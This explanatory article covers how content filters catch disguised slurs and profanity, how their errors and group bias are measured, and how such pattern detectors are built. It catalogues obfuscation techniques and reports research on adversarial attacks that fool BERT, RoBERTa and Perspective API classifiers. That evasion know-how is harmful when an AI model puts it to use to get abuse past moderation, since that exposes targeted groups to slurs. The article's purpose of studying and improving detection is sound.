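# Disguised slurs and profanity: how pattern-based detectors catch them, and when they add to bias against targeted groups

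## What word filters detect and how their errors are counted

A word filter is software that checks written messages for language that the operator of a website, game or chat service does not want. If it finds a match, it may block the message, cover the word with asterisks or send the message to a human moderator. People get round these filters by changing a word's spelling so that readers still recognise it, for example by replacing a letter in "idiot" with a digit or putting full stops between the letters of "damn". Researchers call such a disguised word an obfuscation. To catch disguised words, developers use patterns, which are formulas that match many spellings of a word at once. Critics say that these patterns flag too many harmless messages, and that this harms the people whom slurs insult.

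### Lists, patterns and trained classifiers

Every filter takes in a text and returns either a verdict or a number that the operator turns into one. The simplest kind uses a word list. Discord, a chat service where volunteers run their own communities, offers a tool called AutoMod with three ready-made lists: "Insults and Slurs", "Sexual Content" and "Severe Profanity". Administrators can exempt words their community accepts and add custom rules of up to 1,000 terms each. AutoMod looks for exact matches unless an administrator adds a wildcard, which lets a term match longer words too. In one of Discord's examples, "cat" with a wildcard in front matches "bobcat".

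A regular expression, or regex, is a formula that describes a set of character strings, so a single expression can match both "idiot" and "id1ot". Discord recommends regexes for catching deliberate misspellings, but warns that a badly written one could stop everyone from posting acceptable messages. The result of a match, called a pattern feature, can block a text outright, trigger a rewrite, or serve as one of many inputs to a trained classifier.

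A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be judged abusive or hateful, without needing a word list. For instance, OpenAI's moderation service returns an overall flag and, for each of thirteen categories of harm, a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

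Such scores can mislead users who read them as probabilities. The best-known case is Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that researchers have used since 2017. It will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a test set that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real comment section, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten comments with that score are toxic. Researchers nevertheless used cut-offs such as 0.7 to classify comments as toxic or harmless, often without reporting the choice. A lower cut-off catches more abuse but also flags more harmless text, so a classifier's error rate applies only to the cut-off at which it was measured.

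Perspective also scores each text without information about the speaker, the person addressed or the conversation. Word lists and regexes have the same limit, which matters a great deal for words whose meaning depends on who uses them.

### Slurs, profanity, and hate that contains neither

A slur is a word that insults people as members of a group, such as one defined by race, religion, sexuality or disability. Profanity, such as the mild "damn", is swearing that names no group. General insults such as "idiot" also count as profanity here because they don't single out a group in current use.

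The literature does not reliably separate slurs from profanity and general insults. Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing*, count any highly offensive or vulgar word as profanity, including slurs. *Explain the Flag* (2026) does separate them, in vocabularies of English, French and Greek terms that are derogatory towards a group, but it calls the general insults it leaves out "common slurs". Discord has a single switch for filtering both personal insults and slurs.

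Confusing slurs with profanity matters because different people use them harmlessly. Almost anyone might write "damn" in a harmless message, but a harmless message that contains a slur is more likely to come from someone with a particular reason to write it, such as a member of the targeted group using the word among friends or a person reporting abuse they received. A pattern for disguised slurs can therefore burden one group in a way that an equally well-made pattern for disguised swearing need not.

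Harmless uses of slurs are common enough that a filter match can't be treated as proof of hate. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) draws on 40,000 Reddit comments that each contain a slur. Annotators labelled 51% of them derogatory. In the rest, the writer had reclaimed the word, mentioned it without hostility or used the same spelling to mean something else. The researchers deliberately included communities that support the targeted groups, so the share across Reddit as a whole may be different.

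Hateful text can also contain no listed words. In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) sorted abuse by whether it targets an individual or a group, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. Keywords often reveal explicit abuse, though the researchers warn against relying on them alone even then. Implicit abuse contains no keyword to match, as in "Someone of your background must find this task challenging", an example from *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025).

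Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, compared eleven datasets and found that the share of texts without slurs or swearing ranged from 26.1% to 99.4%. No regex for disguised words will find the hateful texts among those that contain no slurs or swearing.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) uses "toxicity" for rude and disrespectful language in general, and "hate speech" for language that discriminates against a group. If a filter flags "you damn idiot", the flag is correct on a site that bans rudeness but an error on one that bans only hate speech. Error rates from two studies with different rules are therefore not comparable, even when both use the term "toxic".

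### Counting errors

Take an invented filter and 10,000 invented messages, of which human judges consider 1,000 harmful.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful message | 700 (true positives) | 300 (false negatives) |
| Harmless message | 180 (false positives) | 8,820 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags (700 of 1,000, or 70%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags (180 of 9,000, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful (700 of 880, or about 80%). Accuracy is the share of all messages that it classifies correctly. Here it is 95%, but a filter that flagged nothing would still reach 90%.

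A filter's precision falls as the share of abusive traffic falls, even if the filter stays the same. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, therefore reports precision for traffic that is 1%, 5% and 10% harmful. The invented filter's precision is 80% when 10% of traffic is harmful, 65% at 5%, and 26% at 1%, where roughly three flags in four are wrong.

Raw error counts mislead in a similar way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a classifier's results on 4,000 public comments: 3,566 true negatives, 118 false positives, 120 false negatives and 196 true positives. The classifier flags 3% of the harmless comments and misses 38% of the toxic ones, so it leans strongly towards missing abuse. The paper takes the near-equal error counts as a sign that the model leans neither towards over-flagging nor towards missing abuse, but the counts are close because harmless comments outnumber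 toxic ones almost twelve to one.

Comments with a low false-positive rate can still account for many of a detector's errors. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) sorts harmless comments by whether they contain an offensive term. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrongly flagged a smaller share of the comments without such terms than of those with them, but the comments without them made up about half of its false positives.

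Now split the 9,000 harmless messages in the invented example by author.

| Author | Harmless messages | Filter flags | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a targeted group | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Everyone else | 8,500 | 120 | 1.4% |
| All authors | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |

The filter wrongly flags harmless messages from the group 8.5 times as often as those from other people. This difference doesn't show in the overall rate of 2%, because only one in eighteen harmless messages comes from the group.

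Bias amplification here means an increase in that ratio caused by an added component. Suppose the developer adds a pattern that flags 45 more harmless messages, 15 by members of the group and 30 by others. The rates rise to 15% and 1.8%. The filter is now worse for everybody and the gap in percentage points is wider, but the ratio is still 8.5. Suppose instead that the new pattern flags only 30 more harmless messages, all by members of the group. The ratio then climbs to 12.75, but the overall rate rises to only 2.3%, compared with 2.5% in the first case, so a developer who compared only the overall rates would pick the pattern that amplifies bias.

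Published figures often do not allow this check. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category of harm a score that summarises precision across all cut-offs, where 1 is ideal. Hate scores 0.79 and harassment 0.83. The document acknowledges possible bias towards certain demographic attributes but gives no error rates by group. Averages over several test sets can also hide where errors are concentrated. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the filter on the streaming site Twitch, found a low overall false positive rate, but most of the false positives were in a single dataset. Nearly 73% of those false positives contained profanity.

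### Texts about a group, by its members and aimed at it

The invented table is based on knowing who wrote each message. Researchers seldom know this, so they measure bias on different kinds of text: those that mention a group, such as a news report on same-sex marriage; those written by its members, on any subject; and those that attack it. False positive rates are useful for harmless texts about the group or by its members. For attacks, the relevant measure is recall, because low recall leaves the group unprotected.

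*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines how a plain word list affected texts about and by different groups in a huge collection of web pages for training language models. The compilers had removed every page containing a word on a list of "bad" words, which ranged from "sex" to a reclaimed slur. Among pages that mentioned different identities, those naming sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. In a hand-checked sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual.

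To identify texts by members of targeted groups, the study used dialect as an imperfect stand-in for the author's identity. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Nobody judged whether each removed page was harmful, so differences in content may explain an unknown part of these gaps.

The same group can suffer from both kinds of error. In their audit of five commercial moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues found that all five missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and over-flagged harmless content related to them. Researchers who measured only one kind of error would recommend a stricter or looser filter, depending on which kind they measured.

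### The claim to be tested

*Combating Toxic Language* (Zhuo, Yang and Peng, 2025) reviews toxicity detection in software engineering, where the texts are code reviews and project discussions. It uses "adversarial pattern identification" to mean detecting inputs that people have designed to get past a filter, such as disguised slurs and swear words. Zhuo, Yang and Peng warn that the method focuses on groups that are often marginalised, and so risks "amplifying the very patterns it aims to detect rather than addressing root causes".

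Read literally, that would mean that looking for disguised abuse produces more of it. The sentences that follow are about higher false positive rates for language associated with minorities, so the likelier meaning is bias amplification. The claim then has three parts:

1. Patterns raise false flags on harmless text.
2. Those false flags fall more heavily on the groups that slurs target.
3. Patterns leave the causes of abuse untreated.

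Error counts can settle the first two complaints. The test is to run one filter with and without the pattern feature on the same harmless messages, then compare the error rates for members of a targeted group with those for everyone else. The third complaint applies to any filter that acts on a message after someone has written it, whatever the filter's error rates.

The first part seems somewhat plausible at first in the review's own field, because abuse there is rare. Zhuo and colleagues cite a rate of six toxic issues per 1,000 on the code-sharing site GitHub. At that rate, the invented filter above would have a precision of 17%, and a pattern that added even a few false flags would lower it further. Zhuo and colleagues also observe that regexes often err because they cannot interpret context or irony, but give no measurements.

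The review offers no direct evidence for the second part. Its experiments test three language models on classifying 19,651 code review comments, test two of them on rewriting toxic comments, and compare five fine-tuned classifiers. None of the experiments adds or removes a pattern feature. The support comes from a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which concerns trained classifiers. The review cites ToxiGen as an example of adversarial pattern work, but Hartvigsen and colleagues used "adversarial" there to describe machine-written sentences steered to fool a classifier. In ToxiGen, 98.2% of the statements contain no slur or swear word, disguised or otherwise.

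Nozza and Hovy built a tool called PROF to help scientists mask offensive words consistently in their papers. The review also wrongly credits PROF with making classifiers more robust by adding disguised spellings to their training data. The review's example regexes match two common swear words, neither of which names a group.

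## How slurs and swear words are disguised

Because a disguised word has to stay readable, its spelling can't stray far, and most disguises fall into a small number of types.

### Types of disguise

The table applies each type to "idiot".

| Disguise | Example | Can a program recover the word from its letters? |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | id1ot | Yes, with a table of look-alikes |
| Inserted symbols or spaces | i.d.i.o.t | Yes, by deleting the insertions |
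| Repeated letters | idiiiot | Yes, by shortening the run |
| Changed capitals | iDiOt | Yes, by converting to lower case |
| Joined words | youidiot | Yes, if it can find where the word starts |
| Swapped letters | idoit | Only by guessing the order |
| Dropped or masked letters | idot, id*ot | Only by guessing the missing letter |
| Sound-alike spelling | idyot | Only by comparing sounds |
| Emoji or coded substitute | a clown emoji | No |

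Normalisation converts variant characters and spellings to one standard form before a program matches or classifies the text. It works best when the original letters remain, but it can still go wrong. The digit 1 can stand for "i" or "l", and a program that shortens every double letter turns "good" into "god".

Some disguises are ordinary words. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, give the example of "duck", which can also stand in for a swear word. Only the context shows which one the writer meant.

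A disguise doesn't prove hostility either, since members of targeted groups also disguise words to get harmless messages past a filter.

### Why one changed character is enough

A filter that looks for exact matches treats "id1ot" and "idiot" as two unrelated strings. The operator can add "id1ot" to the filter's list, but the number of possible spellings grows very quickly. If each of the five letters in "idiot" has three look-alikes, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, ways to write the word. If the writer can also put a full stop in any of the four gaps between letters, there are 16,384. If letters can also be repeated, there is no upper limit.

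Trained classifiers have a different weakness. Most language models read text as tokens rather than individual letters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while the tokeniser splits rarer words into fragments called subwords. The model learns what each token means from the training texts that contain it. If someone writes "idiot" as "id1ot", the tokeniser may not find the whole word in its vocabulary and may instead cut it into something like "id", "1" and "ot". The model has seldom seen those fragments together, and none of them suggests an insult on its own.

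*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. It also compared four models trained in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. With some characters altered, the three subword models kept 49% to 55% of their normal performance, while the model that reads single characters kept 70%. All four handled deleted words about equally well, which suggests that the tokeniser caused much of the difference. The task did not involve abuse, but a tokeniser splits insults in the same way as other words.

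The problem is worse outside English. In *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, noisy text reduced average performance by 0.15 in English and 0.21 in other languages. Even a spacing error in a Turkish phrase produced meaningless fragments. A tokeniser that works on bytes, the units in which computers store characters, was less affected by noise.

Fragments can also make harmless text look offensive. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly" typed with an extra "s", which a tokeniser may split into a mild swear word and the rare fragment "sembly". The study didn't test whether toxicity classifiers then flag the text.

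### Disguises that people actually write

Many early tests of classifiers used disguises generated by software. Kurita and colleagues took a list of toxic words and shuffled their letters, swapped in look-alike foreign characters or replaced them with similarly spelled words. They also added harmless filler to the comments. These changes cut the recall of a classifier built on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, from 91% to 60% on Wikipedia comments. Since the test combined altered spellings with filler, it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the spellings alone.

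In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) built ANTHRO, a tool that collects disguises people have already written. They gathered about 18 million sentences from nine datasets, including Wikipedia and Reddit comments, tweets, news comments and search queries. They chose datasets with offensive texts because these were likely to contain disguised words.

The tool groups words by sound. It builds on Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames, which keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues added a step that treats look-alikes such as "0" as the letters they resemble. They also allowed codes to keep the first two letters, which separates more words that sound only vaguely alike. With these changes, "idiot", "idiiot" and "idi0t" all get the code ID300.

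To find variants of a word, ANTHRO looks up every collected word with the same code. It then discards those beyond a chosen edit distance, the number of characters one has to add, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. "Idiiot" is one edit away from "idiot", and "idiiiot" is two. A higher limit finds more disguises but also more unrelated words.

Even a low limit lets some bad matches in. "Damn" and "dawn" differ by one letter and share the code D500 in plain Soundex. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) used ANTHRO in a later study, *NoisyHate*, and had to ask people to weed out bad matches. Their instructions gave "dawn" for "damn" as an example of a variant that people are unlikely to write.

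ANTHRO found more than 600,000 variants. It counts different capitalisations separately and includes playful spellings of harmless words, such as "Hi-Larious", so the total is not a count of disguised insults.

Le and colleagues used the collection to check whether people write the disguises that other tools generate. TextBugger imitates typing errors, VIPER adds accents to letters, and DeepWordBug, as Le and colleagues describe it, swaps in look-alikes. The Reddit column below covers five very offensive words and counts only variants that at least 50 people had used. The news column covers about 3,000 offensive words and counts any variant that appeared at least once in a set of 34 million comments.

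| Tool | Variants found on Reddit | Variants found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

Le and colleagues found that people hardly ever write the accented and look-alike spellings that VIPER and DeepWordBug produce, and instead repeat letters, insert hyphens, change capitals and choose spellings that sound like the original. A test that relies on unusual characters is therefore a poor measure of how well a filter handles what its users write.

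### How well the disguises work

Le and colleagues next used each tool to attack classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model from 2019. For each toxic text, the attacking program tried variants of one word after another until the classifier's label changed or it had tried every word. The table shows their results, averaged over both classifiers and three datasets.

| Tool | No added normalisation | Accents and look-alikes converted | Spelling corrector added as well |
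|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 81% | 81% | 66% |
| VIPER | 54% | 9% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 51% | 4% | 2% |
| ANTHRO | 80% | 81% | 74% |

The defence limited to character substitution (middle column) nearly eliminated the attacks that rely on accents and look-alikes, but made no difference to the disguises that people write. The spelling corrector helped only a little, partly because such tools are designed for typing errors that are a few edits away from a known word, and someone can exceed any such limit by repeating a letter often enough.

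VIPER's average of 54% combines very different results for the two models. It fooled RoBERTa almost every time but BERT in at most 13% of cases, because the tested version of BERT removes accents during preprocessing.

The paper's best-known figures, success rates of about 83% against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa, come from a combined attack that could choose from both ANTHRO's and TextBugger's variants, with all the normalisation steps switched on. ANTHRO alone, without added normalisation, averaged 75% against BERT and 85% against RoBERTa.

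All of these rates are for an attacker who can query the classifier repeatedly, which few users of a chat service would do. Le and colleagues also tried a weaker attack on 200 toxic comments, disguising random words with human-written variants. Perspective API caught 95% of the original comments, 90% when a quarter of the text was disguised and 82% when half was. The paper calls these figures precision, but they measure recall because every comment was toxic. When the combined attack chose the variants, Perspective caught only 12%.

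Ye and colleagues turned ANTHRO's variants into a reusable test set called NoisyHate. They disguised one important word in each toxic comment and asked five crowd workers to judge the result, which left 1,339 comments. With a cut-off of 0.5, Perspective caught 81% of the original comments and 67% of the disguised versions. The BERT classifier, the next best on disguised text, caught 56%.

They also ran four spelling correctors on the disguised words. The table shows the lowest and highest share that any of the four restored.

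| Disguise | Worst corrector | Best corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 29% | 70% |
| Dropped letters | 48% | 75% |
| Look-alikes and symbols | 32% | 81% |
| Changed capitals | 87% | 95% |

Google's search suggestions were the best of the four correctors on repeated letters and the worst on symbols. Crowd workers rejected more than 30% of the comments with dropped letters or special characters, so disguises that remove letters also lose the writer some readers.

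A program can easily convert capitals to lower case, but doing so can erase an insult. The capitals in "democRATs" make an ordinary word offensive, and removing them leaves only the name of a political party.

Some tricks also stop working over time. In 2017, researchers showed that adding an extra "i" to "idiot" cut a sentence's Perspective toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.20. When Ye and colleagues tested the same disguised sentence in 2022, it scored 0.88. A published success rate therefore applies only to the version of the filter that was tested.

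### Korean and Chinese disguises

Other writing systems offer more ways to alter a word. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, sorted Korean disguises into five classes and built a test set called KOTOX from them. They explain the classes with mild English equivalents:

- **Phonological:** the spelling changes but the sound stays similar, as in "krazy kat".
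- **Iconological:** the writer uses characters that look similar, as in "h@te sp33ch".
- **Transliteration:** part of the text moves into another script or language, as in "see you mañana".
- **Syntactic:** the writer reorders syllables or changes the spacing, roughly as in "fnuny sentnece".
- **Pragmatic:** the writer scatters symbols or emoji around the words.

The linguists who defined these classes studied disguised text on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com, so the methods aren't limited to hate speech. Lee and colleagues then applied the rules to 2,294 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences. They disguised both sentences in each pair, so a classifier couldn't succeed by flagging everything that looked odd.

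F1 combines precision and recall and reaches 100 for a perfect classifier. A multilingual model trained on undisguised text had an F1 of 95.06 on undisguised sentences and 53.66 on disguised ones. Random guessing would score about 50. The scores of two English-based models fell less, from 91.86 to 69.98 and from 76.69 to 65.88. Training the multilingual model on disguised text restored most of its lost score.

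KOTOX is probably harder for detectors than ordinary traffic, because every disguised sentence in it combines two to four classes of disguise. A detector that only converted look-alike characters would leave at least one other class in each sentence.

Chinese writers can take characters apart. The character for "add" combines those for "strength" and "mouth", so a writer can put the two side by side instead, like writing "VV" for "W". Writers can also borrow similar shapes from Japanese or other scripts. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human readers could identify 99% of the altered characters even without context.

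The models were less accurate on disguised text. Across 176,916 comparisons of a text with its disguised version, the share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of non-harmful texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Only about three quarters of the verdicts that were correct on the original text stayed correct on the disguised version. Warning the models about disguised characters improved results by one or two points.

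Wang and colleagues sometimes disguised only the words that decide whether a text is harmful, and sometimes only the words around them. False flags rose by 5.1 points in the first case and 4.8 in the second. This bears on the claim about bias because strange characters led to false flags even when they concealed nothing offensive. The models may have treated the odd writing as a sign of harm, or failed to process the context that made the text harmless. Wang and colleagues warn developers not to treat unusual writing as a sign of harm, since dialect, mixed scripts and creative typography can look like disguised text.

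Disguised spelling may also matter less than indirect wording. In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that wording Chinese abuse indirectly added about nine percentage points to the share that seven detectors missed. Disguising the characters as well added only about one more point.

### Coded words

A group can create a coded word by giving an existing word or emoji a meaning that outsiders don't know, or by inventing a new word, without needing to alter any letters. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), a study of comments under a single TikTok video, describes food emoji that stand for ethnic groups. Some commenters taught others how to use the codes.

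De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. Sociologists who study these groups identified 399 in-group words on Stormfront and 1,401 on Incels. The researchers asked seven language models, all now dated, to pick out such words from a longer list. The best reached an F1 of 64.4 for Stormfront and 80.0 for Incels. When a model was asked to define Incels terms, 44.7% of its definitions were correct without context, and 90.3% were correct when it also saw ten posts that used the word.

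Incels vocabulary is easier to detect partly because it reuses the same word parts. De Kock and colleagues found that 570 of the 1,401 words contain one of seven recurring parts, such as "maxx". A regex could match all of these words, as well as new ones built from the same parts. But the meaning of such parts can change. Benzoni (2026) reports in *Lexical laundering*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, that "-maxxing" has become everyday slang for self-improvement. A pattern that once singled out members of a misogynist forum would now flag many ordinary TikTok users.

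Benzoni followed several terms from the message board 4chan to larger platforms. Openly abusive compound words mostly stayed on 4chan. A term for junk food, coined there from a conspiracy theory about Jews, spread to wellness videos and mainstream social media, where many people use it without knowing its origin. Benzoni concludes that blocklists can't keep up with new terms.

Keyword searches can be imprecise. Benzoni's search began with about 1,000 terms that researchers had developed over years, but only 30% to 50% of the matching posts were relevant, so a language model had to filter out the rest.

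### How often people use each type

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, counted types of disguise in posts about otome games (romance games aimed mainly at women) on Reddit and the Chinese network Weibo. Language models found the toxic posts and explained which words made them toxic. The researchers then sorted the distinct toxic expressions, 4,013 in Chinese and 606 in English.

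| Type of variation | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.49% | 16.17% |
| Abbreviations | 6.58% | 5.11% |
| Substituted sounds, shapes or symbols | 5.03% | 0.33% |
| Emoji | 1.79% | 1.16% |
| Any of these | 39.89% | 22.77% |

The table counts each expression once, however often people used it. Variation was more common when Zhang and colleagues counted posts instead, appearing in 16,700 of the 24,311 toxic Weibo posts (69%). Those posts drew an average of 27 comments, compared with 8 for other toxic posts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the variations may help posts escape measures that reduce their visibility, but the difference could have other causes.

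These figures don't measure deliberate evasion, because much of the slang, such as "salty" for someone petty, is how people in these communities normally talk. Zhang and colleagues treat the percentages as minimums because posts that the language models missed weren't counted. Gaming fans may also disguise words differently from people who post racial or religious slurs.

With those limits, the study gives a rough idea of how much a detector for character substitution would add to a plain word list. It would have helped with about 5% of the distinct toxic expressions on Weibo and two of the 606 on Reddit. A table of look-alike characters would miss some of the Weibo expressions because they substitute similar sounds. Even with slang excluded, substitution accounts for little more than a third of the remaining variations on Weibo and about a twentieth on Reddit. A word list could catch many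 of the abbreviations and slang terms, but only after someone had noticed and added them.

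## How pattern detectors for disguised words are built

Developers catch disguised words in two main ways. They can write a regex that describes many spellings of a word at once, or they can convert the text to standard spelling and then search it with an ordinary word list. Either way, they have to guess which changes people will make, and nearly every rule based on those guesses also matches some harmless text.

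### Building a regex for one word

Most characters in a regex match themselves, so the regex `damn` finds those four letters wherever they occur in a row. Others have special meanings:

- Square brackets match any one of the characters inside them.
- `+` means one or more of whatever comes before it, and `*` means any number, including none.
- `\W` matches any character that isn't a letter, digit or underscore, such as a space or a full stop.
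- `\b` matches the edge of a word.

The table uses these to build a regex for "damn". Each row adds a feature to the regex in the row above, and all five regexes match both uppercase and lowercase letters.

| Feature added | Regex | Newly catches | Harmless text it newly matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `damn` | damn, damned, goddamn | "damning evidence"; Adamnan, a medieval abbot |
| Look-alikes | `d[a4@]mn` | d4mn, d@mn | the e-mail address fred@mn.example |
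| Repeated letters | `d+[a4@]+m+n+` | daaamn, dammmn | almost nothing |
| Separators | `d+\W*[a4@]+\W*m+\W*n+` | d.a.m.n, d a m n | "Amsterdam, Netherlands"; "the dam near town"; "had a mnemonic" |
| Word boundaries | `\bd+\W*[a4@]+\W*m+\W*n+\b` | nothing | nothing, and it drops every example above |

Allowing repeated letters causes few false matches for "damn" because no common English word looks like "damn" with extra letters. A pattern for "god" that allows repeated letters would also match "good".

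Allowing separators between letters causes the most errors, because the pattern can then match letters from two or three neighbouring words. Without word boundaries, a pattern for "damn" would flag every address that ends in "Amsterdam, Netherlands".

Word boundaries remove these errors by requiring the "d" to start a word and the "n" to end one. They also exclude some correct matches, such as "damned" and "goddamn". The developer can match common endings by adding `(ed)?` before the last boundary, but the pattern will still miss the word if a writer joins it to its neighbour. It will also still match a few harmless texts, such as a list of exam answers that reads "D, A, M, N".

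The finished pattern still misses `dman` and `dmn` because it requires all four letters in the right order. It also misses `d*mn`, but adding an asterisk to the square brackets would fix that.

Moderators can generate such patterns with treeben77's *AutoMod Regex Generator*, a web page that turns a plain word into a regex for Discord's filter. The regex covers letters, numbers, symbols and emoji that could replace each letter, including replacements several characters long. A moderator can therefore use a very broad pattern without working out what else it matches.

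### The Scunthorpe problem

A match inside a longer, harmless word is an example of the Scunthorpe problem. In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because its filter found a swear word in the town's name. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium renamed a god from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories in its upcoming products. It said a main reason was that automatic filters were mistaking part of the name for a racial slur.

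Patterns for disguised words can block more innocent words because they treat more strings as offensive. In 2004 Craig Cockburn reported that the e-mail service Hotmail wouldn't accept his surname. Hotmail first advised him to spell it with a zero instead of the "o". A filter that recognised look-alike characters would have rejected that spelling too.

Detectors usually use word boundaries to avoid flagging innocent words that contain a slur, but this doesn't work for usernames, which often run several words together. Graber (2023) explained this difficulty on behalf of the social network Bluesky in *Letter to the Community*. A useful filter has to find slurs inside longer usernames, yet many innocent names contain the same letters.

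Some developers would rather miss disguised words than censor harmless ones. Discourse, a forum program, lets administrators censor words, but its developers deliberately left out wildcards when they added the feature. According to a reply in *Support for wildcards in word censoring*, a thread on Discourse's own forum, wildcards would have censored parts of "assumptions", "title" and "Scunthorpe". Another participant warns that "People aren't 'good' at regex."

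Word boundaries can also fail in languages other than English. In JavaScript, the programming language used in web pages, `\b` counts only unaccented Latin letters, digits and the underscore as parts of a word. *Censored pattern*, another Discourse thread, discusses a regex meant to censor "hello" in English and Russian. The Russian half can't match a word with spaces around it, because `\b` doesn't match between a space and a Cyrillic letter.

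Accented letters cause the opposite error. JavaScript treats the "é" in the French word "damnés" as the end of a word, so the finished pattern above would flag *Les Damnés de la terre*, the original title of Frantz Fanon's *The Wretched of the Earth*.

### Testing the review's patterns

Zhuo and colleagues, who make the claim about bias in their review, give two example patterns. The one for "fuck", `f[\*@_\-]+ck`, matches an "f", then one or more of the symbols `*`, `@`, `_` and `-`, then "ck". The one for "shit", `s#+it`, matches the word with one or more `#` in place of the "h".

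| Text | Does either pattern match? |
|---|---|
| `f*ck` | Yes |
| `f**k` | No, because the "c" is missing |
| `fcuk` | No, because it contains no symbol |
| `s#it` | Yes |
| `sh*t` | No, because the pattern accepts only `#`, and only in place of the "h" |
| `ref_ck`, a possible name for a clock signal in code | Yes, wrongly |
| `docs#items`, as at the end of a web link | Yes, wrongly |

The review gives `f**k` as an example of a disguised spelling that a regex can flag, but the review's own regex misses it. A pattern that allows any two characters between the "f" and the "k" would catch `f**k`, but also "folk" and "fork". This would cause many false positives on GitHub, where a "fork" is a copy of a project.

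Neither pattern matches the ordinary spelling of its word, so both need a word list alongside them. The review recommends removing links from the text, which would prevent the error with `docs#items`, and later removing symbols. The patterns have to run before the symbols are removed, because removing them turns `f*ck` into "fck" and neither pattern can then match anything.

Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that a developer has to anticipate each substitution. They offer the two regexes only as illustrations, and patterns this narrow would add few flags, whether correct or mistaken.

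### Converting the text first

Normalisation uses one shared table of character substitutions, so individual patterns don't need to list them. For example, given "1.D.1.0.T", the program converts the text to lower case, deletes the full stops, and uses the table to replace "1" with "i" and "0" with "o". The result is "idiot", which a plain word list can catch.

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard catalogue of computer characters, publishes a list of characters that people confuse, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter with the same shape. Developers can start from this list, but a filter for disguised words also needs entries for looser resemblances, such as "4" for "a".

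One table can handle thousands of words, while a regex needs its own set of brackets for every letter of every word. But the table also changes harmless text. Players of Dungeons & Dragons write "1d10" for a roll of one ten-sided die. If the program deletes spaces as well as converting digits, "roll 1d10 to hit" becomes "rollidiotohit", which contains "idiot". Keeping the spaces would avoid this error, but the program would miss words disguised by putting spaces between their letters.

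Other detectors compare whole words instead of converting characters. They may look for words that sound like a listed word or are within a small edit distance of one. Short words have many close neighbours. For example, "damp", "darn" and "dame" are all one edit away from "damn", and "idiom" is one edit away from "idiot".

Requiring both tests to agree removes some of these errors. In plain Soundex, "idiot" has the code I330 and "idiom" has I350, so a detector that also compared sounds would not flag "idiom". But comparing sounds can also block harmless words. In 2008 the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's own name because its filter worked by sound, and "wh" in Māori is usually pronounced like "f".

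### Blocking, rewriting and counting

The harm from a wrong match depends on what the program does next. Given the invented comment "Damn, this d4mn build finally works", a program can block the comment, rewrite "d4mn" as "damn", or count two swear words and pass that count to a classifier.

With **blocking**, a pattern match is enough to reject the text. Bluesky introduced its filter in July 2023, after users reported an account with a racial slur as its username. According to Graber, Bluesky put a simple word list in place the same night and added a system that looked for approximate matches the next day. The software rejected some usernames automatically and sent others to human moderators, who could consider the context. Bluesky later extended the system to display names and to feed and list names.

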